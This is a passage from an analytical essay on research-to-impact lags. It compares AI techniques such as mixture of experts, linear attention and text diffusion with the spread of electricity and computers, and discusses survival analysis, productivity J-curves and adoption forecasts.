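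Lags in medicine are longer. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* lists an estimate that drugs take an average of 28 years to get from the enabling research to the market, with a range of 11 to 67. The 17 years in its title is a popular figure, but *How long does biomedical research take* notes that three studies arrived at it by measuring different parts of the process. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study of prominent basic research with clear medical promise, only a quarter of which had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Where the research succeeded, the median time to a widely cited study in humans was 24 years.

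A lag of a decade or more is therefore normal in several fields, and two or three decades are not unusual in medicine. The 16 years between the neural language model of 2000 and Google Translate's switch to neural translation were long by these standards, but not extraordinary.

### Seven AI techniques

The table below covers seven AI techniques that eventually succeeded. A strong result here means that the technique matched or beat leading methods on a recognized test, or did something they could not. The dates of wide use are approximate.

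| Technique | First proposal | First strong result | Wide use | Years from strong result to wide use | Longest wait it could show by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989, zip codes | 2012 | 23 | 37 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009, handwriting contests | 2016 | 7 | 17 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, language modelling and translation | 2024 | 7 | 9 |
| Fast weights and linear attention | 1991 | 2020, fast generation of long sequences | 2025 | 5 | 6 |
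| Diffusion image models | 2015 | 2020, small photographs | 2022 | 2 | 6 |
| Learning from human preferences | 2011 | 2017, simulated robots and video games | 2022 | 5 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1992 | 2024, competition mathematics | 2025 | 1 | 2 |

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then make a new image from pure noise. When a model learns from human preferences, as GPT-3 did during instruction tuning, a second network predicts which outputs people will prefer, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a language model when its final answer is correct, which teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 12% for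 the earlier GPT-4o.

The median wait for a technique to have an impact is 32 years from its first proposal but only five years from its first strong result. Most of that wait came before anyone had a result that would have impressed an outsider.

Both figures depend on debatable dates. The 33-year gap for reinforcement learning starts in 1992 with REINFORCE, a general method for learning from rewards. Starting instead with STaR, a 2022 method that trained language models on their own successful reasoning, shortens the gap to three years. The 23-year gap for convolutional networks is also doubtful, because American banks were using them to read cheques by the late 1990s, so their technical dormancy for that task lasted less than a decade. They spread to most other kinds of image only after 2012.

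Mixture of experts and linear attention both go back to 1991 and became common only recently, for different reasons.

### Mixture of experts

In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed dividing a task among several small networks, called experts. Another network, the gate, sets the weight of each expert's answer for each input. They tested the idea on recordings of four vowels. The combined system learned to tell the vowels apart in about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network, but its final accuracy was no higher. Every expert processed every recording, so the design did not reduce the computation needed for each one.

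The saving came from running only a few experts for each word. Shazeer and colleagues at Google got this to work on a large scale in 2017, with a gate that chose from as many as thousands of experts and left the rest idle. This let them build a language model with 137 billion weights, far more than any ordinary network of the time, without a matching increase in computation. It also created a new problem, because a gate tends to favour whichever experts are slightly better at the start, and these then get more training and become better still. To counter this, they added noise to the gate's choices and penalized it for using the experts unevenly.

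It took about seven more years for the design to become standard. The experts sit on many chips, which have to exchange data constantly, and training was often unstable. In 2021 Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer blamed these problems and the design's complexity for its slow adoption. Their simpler version used one expert per word and reached a given quality up to seven times as fast as a comparable ordinary Transformer. All the experts also have to be in memory even though most are idle, so the design suits a company that serves millions of people but not one person with one graphics chip.

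The French company Mistral released Mixtral, an influential open mixture-of-experts model, in December 2023. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each word, so training it took about one-eighteenth of the compute that an ordinary model of its size would need for the same text. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2 all used mixture of experts. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights.

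The missing complement was mostly model size. Skipping most of the weights saves little in a network with only a few thousand, but at today's sizes the saving determines what a laboratory can afford. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that the gain from mixture of experts rises with training compute. The 1991 version already had the experts and the gate, but not the skipping that now makes the technique worthwhile, so a wait of seven years from 2017 describes its history better than one of 33 years from 1991.

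### Linear attention

A Transformer's attention gets expensive with long texts. For each new word, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key, another such list, for every earlier word. The better the match, the more of that word's value, a third list, goes into the result:

output = Σ e^(q·k_i) v_i / Σ e^(q·k_i)

Doubling the length of a text therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, and the program has to store every key and value. The simplest form of linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division. The sum can then be rearranged:

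Σ (q·k_i) v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = W q

The table W no longer depends on the query, so the program can build it as it reads, adding v kᵀ for each new word and then discarding the key and value. If each key and value has 128 numbers, W has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per word, or 25.6 million after 100,000 words.

The drawback is that new entries can interfere with old ones. Suppose W stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), which makes it (3, 5). The query (1, 0) returns 3. If the program then stores 7 under (1, 0), W becomes (10, 5), and the same query returns 10, the sum of the old and new values. The delta rule, a learning method from 1960, avoids this by first looking up the current value, 3, and then adding only the difference, 4. W becomes (7, 5), and the query returns 7. Even with the delta rule, a table of fixed size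 can keep only a limited number of items distinct.

Jürgen Schmidhuber described essentially this table in 1991. He had one network quickly change the weights of another while reading a sequence, called these "fast weights", and tested the method on small artificial tasks. Hardly anyone needed the technique then, because researchers had no computationally demanding attention to replace and no long texts to process. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues derived linear attention by modifying the Transformer, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast. A year later, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber added the delta rule and showed that the two ideas are mathematically equivalent. This supports the 1991 date, though Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in it.

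The delta rule was still as poorly suited to graphics chips as a recurrent network, because each update needs the table left by the previous one. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to process whole blocks of text in parallel.

A similar method developed from state-space models, which come from control engineering. These models summarize everything that has happened so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which they update at each step. In Mamba, published by Gu and Dao in December 2023, the current word determines what the model keeps and what it discards. The following year, Dao and Gu showed that a version of Mamba is also a form of linear attention.

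Several large models now combine these methods with ordinary attention, which is still used in some layers for exact recall. MiniMax-01, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses linear attention in seven layers out of eight. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses linear attention with the delta rule in three layers out of four, as does Qwen3.5. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine Mamba layers for each attention layer.

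But MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its next major model, M2, in October 2025. The company said its mixed design had matched ordinary attention on the usual tests but was worse at multi-step reasoning in larger models. It is too early to call linear attention the best practical choice, so the 2025 date in the table marks only when it came into wide use.

### Are the gaps getting shorter?

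In the table, the wait after the first strong result falls from 23 years for a technique from 1989 to a year or two for some recent ones. The table can exaggerate any acceleration because it includes only techniques that have already had an impact. A technique whose first strong result came in 2017 appears only if its impact came within nine years, so any that need 20 years are missing.

This effect, truncation, can make waits appear to be getting shorter when they aren't. If every technique had a 5% chance of catching on each year, whenever it was invented, the average wait would always be 20 years. By 2026, 84% of the techniques from 1990 would have caught on, after an average of 13.3 years, and 37% of those from 2017 would have caught on, after an average of 4.7 years. Someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that waits had become almost two-thirds shorter.

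Published studies also give recent work less time to show long lags. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, found that the average time from a sleeping chemistry paper to its first patent citation fell from 14.7 years for papers of 1980–1982 to 10.1 for those of 1992–1994. He found similar falls in physics and engineering but advised caution because individual lags varied so much. His patent citations end in 2013, so a paper from 1980 could show a lag of up to 33 years, but one from 1994 could show at most 19. The European Research Council's average of 3.7 years comes from projects funded between 2007 and 2016, which also left little time for long lags. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that citation lags for AI patents seem shorter in the latest decade because the data end in 2019.

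Counting backwards from patents avoids this, and some studies using this method find that lags are growing. In human–computer interaction, the median lag rose from around five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) reports that the lag in clean energy has grown from about five years to about eight since the 1980s.

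But measuring gaps backwards, from a patent to the papers it cites, can also make them appear to lengthen, because an older field has more old work to cite. The oldest papers in the human–computer interaction study date from 1980, so a 1989 patent could reach back at most nine years, while a 2014 patent could reach back 34. The algorithms behind Wissner-Gross's six AI successes were 18 years old on average, and their ages show a similar pattern, from 10 years for the 1994 success to 23 for the 2015 one.

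Mansfield's follow-up study is better evidence for shorter lags. According to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, he found a significantly shorter lag for products introduced between 1986 and 1994 than for the earlier ones. He again counted only research from the previous 15 years, so a change in that limit cannot explain the difference. But this is only one comparison, it covers large American firms, and its data are three decades old.

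### Counting techniques that have not paid off

Medical researchers have a standard way to deal with truncation. In a trial that lasts five years, many patients are still alive at the end, and leaving them out would make a treatment look much worse than it is. Survival analysis keeps them in the calculation for as long as anyone observed them. The usual tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share still waiting after time t:

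S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i), for all t_i ≤ t

For AI techniques, d_i is the number that catch on after exactly t_i years, and n_i is the number that had not yet caught on and were still under observation just before then. A technique observed for nine years without catching on counts in n_i for values of t_i up to nine years, then drops out.

Take the seven waits in the table: 1, 2, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 23 years. Their median is five. Now add seven imaginary techniques that had a strong result in 2017 and have not caught on. The share still waiting after seven years is

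13/14 × 12/13 × 10/12 × 8/10 = 8/14, or 57%

More than half of the techniques have still had no impact nine years after their invention, so the median gap is longer than nine years, not five. Any estimate beyond nine years would be based entirely on convolutional networks.

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, applied this method to 1,747 papers on topics such as fairness and privacy in AI. They report that such papers take an average of one year to reach a public code repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. But the papers date from 2015 to 2022, and patents had cited only 97 of them by the end. The eight-year figure is therefore only a lower limit, and most of the papers may never reach a patent.

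That points to a weakness of the method, which treats a technique that will never work the same as one that will work later. If a better technique has taken over the task, an analyst should record the older one separately instead of counting it as still awaiting impact.

Survival analysis also cannot correct for a badly chosen sample. All seven techniques in the table were chosen because they succeeded. A fair sample would include, for example, every method reported at a major conference in 1991, 2001 or 2011 to beat the standard one. It would probably show that most promising techniques never catch on, and that those that haven't caught on after ten years have a modest chance of ever doing so.

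### What more researchers and money could change

There are good reasons to expect that some waits have actually become shorter. The clearest is that training compute has been growing faster. A technique that needs a thousand times more compute has to wait for about ten doublings. That took about 17 years at the pace before 2010, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate at one doubling every 20 months. At one doubling every six months, it takes five years.

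A larger field also has more people who might try an old idea again. Van Raan argues similarly that as more new papers appear, an old one is more likely to be cited. Researchers now often publish their code with their papers, so others can test a method within days. After 2020, for example, several groups improved linear attention in parallel, and companies that wanted to process long documents cheaply had reason to pay for large trials.

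But growth can make an idea harder to notice. Septiandri and colleagues suggest that researchers may be producing papers on popular topics such as fairness faster than inventors can use them, which lowers the chance that any one paper will reach a patent. Convincing tests also require more computing power than they used to. In 1989 LeCun's group could show the value of convolutional networks on a single workstation, while MiniMax discovered the weakness of its mixed design only with larger models.

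Money therefore probably helps most with techniques that fit into today's large language models, because companies can try them quickly and profit from even a small saving. The wait between a strong result and wide use has probably become shorter for these techniques since about 2012. Techniques that would need different chips, different data or a different kind of model have gained much less from the boom, and there is little evidence that their waits have changed. The shorter waits for language model techniques also depend partly on training compute continuing to grow fast. If that growth slowed to its pace before 2010, a technique that needs a thousand times more compute would again have to wait 17 years for it.

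## How does the neural language model's delay compare with those of electricity and computers?

People use language models in most kinds of office work, so electricity and computers are closer comparisons than a single paper or patent. Economists call inventions with such broad uses general-purpose technologies. Factories had electric motors and offices had computers for decades before national statistics showed much gain in productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

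### Why users have to invent too

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. In their account, such a technology is useful across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. It opens up opportunities but is not a finished solution. David and Wright (1999) quote the pair's example of the electric motor in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Motors reduced energy costs and also made more efficient factories possible, but someone had to invent the new factory designs.

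The two kinds of invention encourage each other. Better motors make redesigning factories more worthwhile, and every redesigned factory adds to the market for better motors. But their dependence on each other can also cause delay. A motor manufacturer cannot charge for all the benefit its customers get, and the customers don't want to redesign a factory for a motor that may never arrive. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, both sides therefore tend to invest too little and too late.

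Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* builds a model of economic growth on this idea. In the model, each new general-purpose technology leads companies to invest in complements. Output grows slowly or falls while they do so, and growth speeds up only once enough complements exist.

### From the steam engine to the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the best-known example of such a delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity replaced. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if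 a different layout would have suited the order of work better.

Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery in 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower arrived in 1885. In 1889, American manufacturers had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.3% of their total capacity for driving machines. Printers and clothing makers were among the first to adopt them, because they valued cleanliness and a steady speed. In 1891 Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but steam was still cheaper for large amounts, which gave large factories a good reason to wait.

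Early buyers mostly put electric motors where the steam engine had been. A professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the new motors in the basement, near the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam some distance upriver, but inside the building the shafts and belts worked as before.

Next came group drive, which gave each group of machines its own short shaft and motor, so the factory no longer had to turn every shaft to run a few machines. Unit drive later gave each machine its own motor. Engineers could then do without the shafts and place the machines in the order of production, on a single floor. The building could be lighter because its walls no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

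David and Wright give two main reasons why unit drive took until the 1920s to spread. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual factories. Owners would also have lost money by scrapping steam-age factories that still worked, and group drive let them add motors to the equipment they had. Unit drive paid off best in new factories, and in the 1920s companies had the money and confidence to build many. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

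Productivity rose at the same time. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12% from 1909 to 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by half in the next ten years. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few exceptional industries cannot explain the acceleration.

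The motor's share of this is less certain. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading too. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and the new labour market together. Their best evidence for the motor's own contribution is that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

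### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Businesses began using computers in the 1950s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the "computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but slowed again after about ten years. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs of a coming surge like that of the 1920s. They were right about the surge, but it was shorter than the earlier one, which by their account lasted into the 1970s. *General Purpose Technologies*, by Jovanovic and Rousseau, finds that electricity spread more broadly through the economy than computers did, and that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

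*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that part of such a slowdown is measurement error. To use a new general-purpose technology, a company has to train people, write software and change its procedures. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts record little of it as investment.

Suppose 100 people make 100 units of a product a year. The company moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures for two years, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics include everyone's work but not the new procedures. When the ten return, the company makes 115 units a year. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, which overstates the improvement, because part of the increase is a return on the 20 person-years spent on the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity first dips below the true figure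 and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The error disappears once the company's investment in this kind of work becomes steady.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, they are presumably also paying for its software, skills and procedures. The researchers compare companies statistically to estimate how much of this extra value tends to accompany each dollar of, say, computer equipment. With this adjustment, they put American productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official figure. Most of the effect came from software, while the effect of AI was small but growing.

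The method depends on stock prices being roughly right. Investors may also pay more for a company because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic about its technology. During a bubble in AI shares, the method would count the overvaluation as hidden capital.

The J-curve is also hard to use for prediction, because at the bottom of the J, a technology that will eventually transform the economy looks the same in official statistics as one that companies are wasting money on. Weak productivity growth after a new technology arrives is therefore compatible with a large later gain but isn't evidence that one will come. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention Robert Gordon's rival explanation for the slow growth of the 2010s, that the new technology was less promising than people thought.

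### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Electricity and computers are a small sample, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity and personal computers, in up to 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For each technology in each country, Comin and Hobijn estimated the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its adoption there.

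Records of when a technology first arrived are often missing, so they inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Leaving out their adjustment for national income, the formula is

log(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. The last term makes growth fast at first and then slower. Its contribution to growth is c / (t − T), which is c/5 after five years and c/50 after fifty. The technology therefore probably arrived recently if growth in a country is slowing sharply, and long ago if growth has been steady for a long time. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and used the same values for other countries.

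For steam and motor ships, this gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Each is the date that best fits the growth of the country's merchant fleet, not the year a steamship first entered its harbour. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology. In 394 of them, the formula put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. They discarded these, along with 51 imprecise results. Because nearly a third of the results were impossible, individual dates among the rest may also be unreliable, though averaging should partly cancel out errors in opposite directions.

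The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. (In the version published in 2010, Comin and Hobijn give an average of 45.) Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Lags have been getting shorter for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

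Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), have since extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Where the count starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 |
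| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, public launch in Japan | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

Their summary gives an average of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but their table lists only two such technologies, at 7 and 2 years.

The bigger problem is that the counts start at different stages. The count for solar power starts with a laboratory demonstration, so its 56 years include decades when solar cells were too expensive for most uses. The count for mobile networks starts when a company was already selling the service. The lag for solar power therefore includes technical dormancy as well as diffusion, while the lag for 4G includes only diffusion. This difference explains some of the apparent acceleration in the newer data.

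Truncation, which makes recent lags look short because long ones have not ended yet, is probably a smaller problem here. The lag for personal computers was 19 years or less in 99% of the countries with usable estimates, well below the 30-year maximum that could be observed in data ending in 2003. The general trend towards faster arrival therefore seems real.

ChatGPT had almost no adoption lag if the count starts at its launch. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that it had users in virtually every country within days, because people already had the internet and the devices they needed. The lag was about 22 years if the count starts at a laboratory demonstration, as it does for solar power.

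Arrival is only the start of diffusion. Fink and colleagues estimate that once a technology has arrived, developing economies use it about half as intensively as rich ones, though mobile networks are an exception. The lags also don't show when a technology raised productivity. Electricity had arrived in the United States, by Comin and Hobijn's kind of measure, long before factories made much use of it.

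### Setting the language model beside the motor and the computer

The table below compares the three technologies' delays using the same measure. The dates are approximate, and several depend on which task we count as important.

| | Electric motor | Computer | Neural language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early working demonstration | 1837, battery-powered motor | 1945, ENIAC | 2000, win over the trigram |
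| Best practical choice for an important task | 1885, small workshops and printers | early 1950s, large-scale record keeping | 2016, translation |
| Clear effect on national productivity | 1920s | mid-1990s | not yet |
| Technical dormancy | about 48 years | about 6 years | 16 years |
| From practical to productive | about 35–40 years | about 45 years | 10 years so far |

The neural language model's delay came before it was practical, while the electric motor was delayed both before and after. David's history covers only the motor's later delay, because it starts with the power stations of the 1880s. Thomas Davenport had patented an electric motor in 1837, but it ran on batteries, which made its power far too expensive. The motor therefore went without a necessary complement, affordable power, for even longer than the neural language model did. The computer is a clearer contrast with the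 language model, because governments and businesses found uses for it almost at once and its delay came afterwards.

The language model has also had little time to show a long diffusion lag. Most of its delay so far came before 2016, but the delay since then could still become the longer part. If the language model took as long as the electric motor to go from being practical to clearly raising productivity, it would do so in the early 2050s. Counting from 2022, when language models became useful as general assistants, would move that date six years later.

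People have adopted the language model far faster than they adopted electricity or computers. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, though many people must use both. Electric motors, by contrast, took more than 30 years from their first factory use to supply half the power in American manufacturing.

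The economic effect is much smaller. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and higher share prices, so they would exist even if nobody did useful work with the data centres. Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

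Users are at least starting to develop inventions that build on the technology, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory predicts. Scherer (2026), in *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach*, reports that patent filings on generative AI boomed over the previous two years and spread beyond software companies to industries such as utilities and manufacturing. But a company may file a patent on an idea well before it redesigns a power station or factory to use it.

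### Does wide use make a technology important?

The historian David Edgerton would distrust much of this comparison. In *The Shock of the Old*, he argues that histories of technology focus on inventions and their early years, and so date their importance too early. People usually make the most use of a technology decades after its invention. Steam power, the symbol of the industrial revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to other sources of power. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s.

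Edgerton also doubts that economists have good grounds for choosing their general-purpose technologies. Economists include the steam engine, but they could as easily have chosen all heat engines, including petrol and diesel engines and turbines. If electricity covers radio and telephones, it is hard to say where it ends and information technology begins. Metalworking and synthetic chemistry are also everywhere, but they are rarely listed. He suspects that the usual choices are just the technologies enthusiasts have talked about most. David and Wright similarly worry that history may not have been long enough for all the separate revolutions implied by longer lists, which include lasers and the factory system.

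Edgerton's most useful point for language models is that a technology can be widely used without being important. The paper clip is everywhere, but without it we would use staples or folders and lose very little. To measure what a technology contributes, we have to compare it with the best alternative. Robert Fogel did this for American railways by estimating the cost of moving the same people and goods by canal and wagon. In his rough calculation, railways added less than 5% to US output in 1890, so without them the country would have reached that year's output in 1891 or 1892.

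A billion users is also less impressive by the same test. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe could have found one with a search engine, so the chatbot saves them only a minute or two. Google Translate's older system could already produce translations, so the benefit of switching to neural networks in 2016 was fewer errors. Language models matter most where the alternative is expensive, such as hours of a specialist's work, or where there is no alternative.

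But Fogel's kind of calculation probably underestimates general-purpose technologies. It compares two ways of doing the same task, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory is about new uses that people invent later. A similar comparison at the Taftville mill in 1895 would have measured the difference between turning a shaft with a motor and with steam, but it would have missed the single-storey factory, because hardly anyone had built one yet. Edgerton accepts that comparing the real world with an imaginary one is unsatisfactory, but says it is unavoidable, because anyone who calls a technology important is already doing it.

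### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, a person's or company's decision to use them, and their spread through society. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the other stages, because people, organizations and laws change at their own pace.

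Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an independent evaluation. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most systems that make predictions about individuals, for instance in criminal justice, still use decades-old statistical methods.

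They were unimpressed by early figures on the use of generative AI. In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by between 0.1% and 0.9%. This is how a billion people can use a technology without much effect on national output. The figures are over two years old, and both the hours and the time saved have probably grown, but productivity will not rise much until one of them is large.

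Brooks is even more sceptical. His four time scales allow twenty years or more for deployment and over fifty for reshaping an economy. He says that software costs nothing to copy, but many businesses wait to see how it works out for others, and some don't want to change how they work. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, particularly with generative AI, Brooks replied that this was the usual mistake of thinking "this time is different".

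The evidence is against him on that point. Comin and Hobijn's lags have been shrinking for two hundred years, so expecting a new technology to spread faster than an old one just extends the trend. Brooks could fairly answer that they measured when technologies arrived in a country, whereas he is talking about when they changed its economy. The table above gives no sign that this second interval is shrinking, since it was about as long for the computer as for the motor, but two cases are too few to settle the matter.

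Access to ChatGPT spread quickly because language models run over the existing internet, whereas electric cars, in WIPO's comparison, need new charging stations. People often answer forecasts of slow deployment by pointing out that AI does not have to wait for new infrastructure. But the Taftville mill also connected a motor to its existing shafts fairly easily, and the later redesign was the difficult part. An office that adds a chatbot to procedures designed for people may be at a similar stage.

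Still, offices are easier to change than factories were. Factory owners put off electrification because their existing buildings were expensive and still worked. Most office procedures exist as software, documents and habits, which a company can replace without rebuilding. Regulation may be a more lasting obstacle. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval. But rules can change. Genetically modified cotton covered 80% of American cotton fields after about ten years, while South Africa reached the same share in five, partly because it had simplified its approval process.

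Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if AI systems were as capable as human workers, companies would find them easier to bring in than new employees. Such a system could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and each copy could pass on what it learned to the others. He concluded that slow adoption mostly reflects abilities the models still lack, and that people who blame diffusion are making excuses for the models.

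Patel's argument is strongest for work that consists of reading, writing and programming, including much of the work of connecting AI to a company's existing software. It is weaker where adoption depends on a regulator's approval, on somebody accepting legal responsibility for mistakes, or on machines that take years to build. The argument also changes how to interpret slow early adoption. If old procedures are the obstacle, better models will not help much until companies reorganize, but if models lack the necessary abilities, adoption could speed up suddenly when a new model has them.

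Comparing young companies with established ones could help tell these two explanations apart. In the 1920s, the owner of a new factory could use unit drive from the first day, while older competitors still had shafts on their ceilings. A company founded today likewise has no old procedures to replace. If reorganization is the main obstacle, companies that have organized their work around AI from the start should be far more productive than established ones using the same models. If they are only slightly more productive, the models' limitations are more likely to be the main obstacle.

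## Which of today's techniques might still be waiting for their impact?

By 2003 the neural language model had been shown to work and had measurably outperformed n-grams, but it obviously lacked computing power. A technique that is similarly waiting for its impact today should have a working demonstration, a measured advantage over existing methods, and an identifiable need that hasn't yet been met. The unmet need matters most, because if nobody can name it, a technique that is waiting looks the same as one that has failed.

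Mixture of experts and linear attention would have been good candidates a few years ago, but several large models now use them. The six techniques below have not become standard in the strongest models, although companies already sell products based on some of them.

### Text diffusion

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and then revises them. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes one such model. During training, a program replaces some of the tokens in a passage with random ones, and the network learns to predict the originals. To write, the network starts with 256 random tokens and revises them over about 12 rounds.

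Within a round, the network chooses each token without seeing the other choices. If either Los Angeles or New York would fit, the network might write "Los York" and have to fix it in a later round.

Diffusion began with images in 2015, and in 2021 Austin and colleagues set out a general version for text. Its main advantage is speed. A chip that serves one person spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so processing 256 tokens takes DiffusionGemma only 3.2 times as long as processing one takes an ordinary model. A round lasts 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 finished tokens on average:

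19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model. With the best available speed-up, Gemma 4 writes 303 tokens per second on the same chip. The retraining lowered the model's score from 88.3% to 69.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 82.3% to 73.2% on a test of graduate-level science. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most. DiffusionGemma also loses its speed advantage when many people use the chip at once. At around 32 simultaneous requests, ordinary Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total, because the chip can work on many people's tokens each time it fetches the weights.

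The start-up Inception's whole business depends on text diffusion. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, is a Stanford professor who helped develop diffusion models for images. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, released in October 2026. The model generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks, at four to eight times their speed. Those are OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, so the results don't show that diffusion can match the strongest autoregressive models. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, points out that speed matters most for agents and coding tools, which call a model many times in a row.

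The main objection to diffusion language models is the amount of compute needed to train them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. At 10^20 FLOP, a full diffusion model needed 12.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well, or 17.8 times when the same models were scored with an older method. The gap shrank to 3.0 times for a model that writes blocks of four tokens in order and uses diffusion only within each block. But such a model can finish at most four tokens per round, so it loses most of diffusion's speed advantage.

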